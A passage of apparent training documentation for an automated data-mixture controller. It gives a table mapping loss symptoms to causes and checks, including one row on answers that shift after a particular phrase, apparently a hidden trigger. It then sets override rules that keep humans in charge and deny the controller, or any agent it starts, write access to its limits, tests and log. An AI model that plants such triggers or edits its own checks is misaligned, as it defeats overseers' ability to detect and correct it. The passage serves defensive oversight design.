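| A source's share rises while its held-out loss stays flat | Unpredictable text | Read its highest-loss documents; train a copy without the source |
| Training loss falls well below held-out loss | Memorisation | Count the passes over the source |
| All losses fall faster at the same moment | Lower learning rate | Compare with the copy on the fixed mixture |
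| Loss is flat and the share is at its minimum | Nothing left to learn, or learning has not begun | Give a copy a much larger share of the source |
| Weights swing up and down | Noise, or updates that come too often | Average over more readings; update less often |
| Loss falls on the first held-out set but not on the second | Fitting to noise, or held-out text in the training data | Search the training data for the first set |
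| Loss falls but task scores don't | Gains on tokens that don't decide answers | Measure the loss on correct answers |
| Losses look normal, but answers change in one format or after one phrase | Rare documents or a hidden trait | Test older saved versions; list recent changes in the mixture |

**Overrides.** Anyone on duty may switch the run to the fixed mixture without asking. Turning the controller back on or loosening a limit should require two people, one of whom did not help build the controller, and a written reason in the log. The controller should have no write access to the limits, the tests, the log or the fallback mixture. If the controller is an agent, the same restriction applies to any code it writes and any agent it starts.
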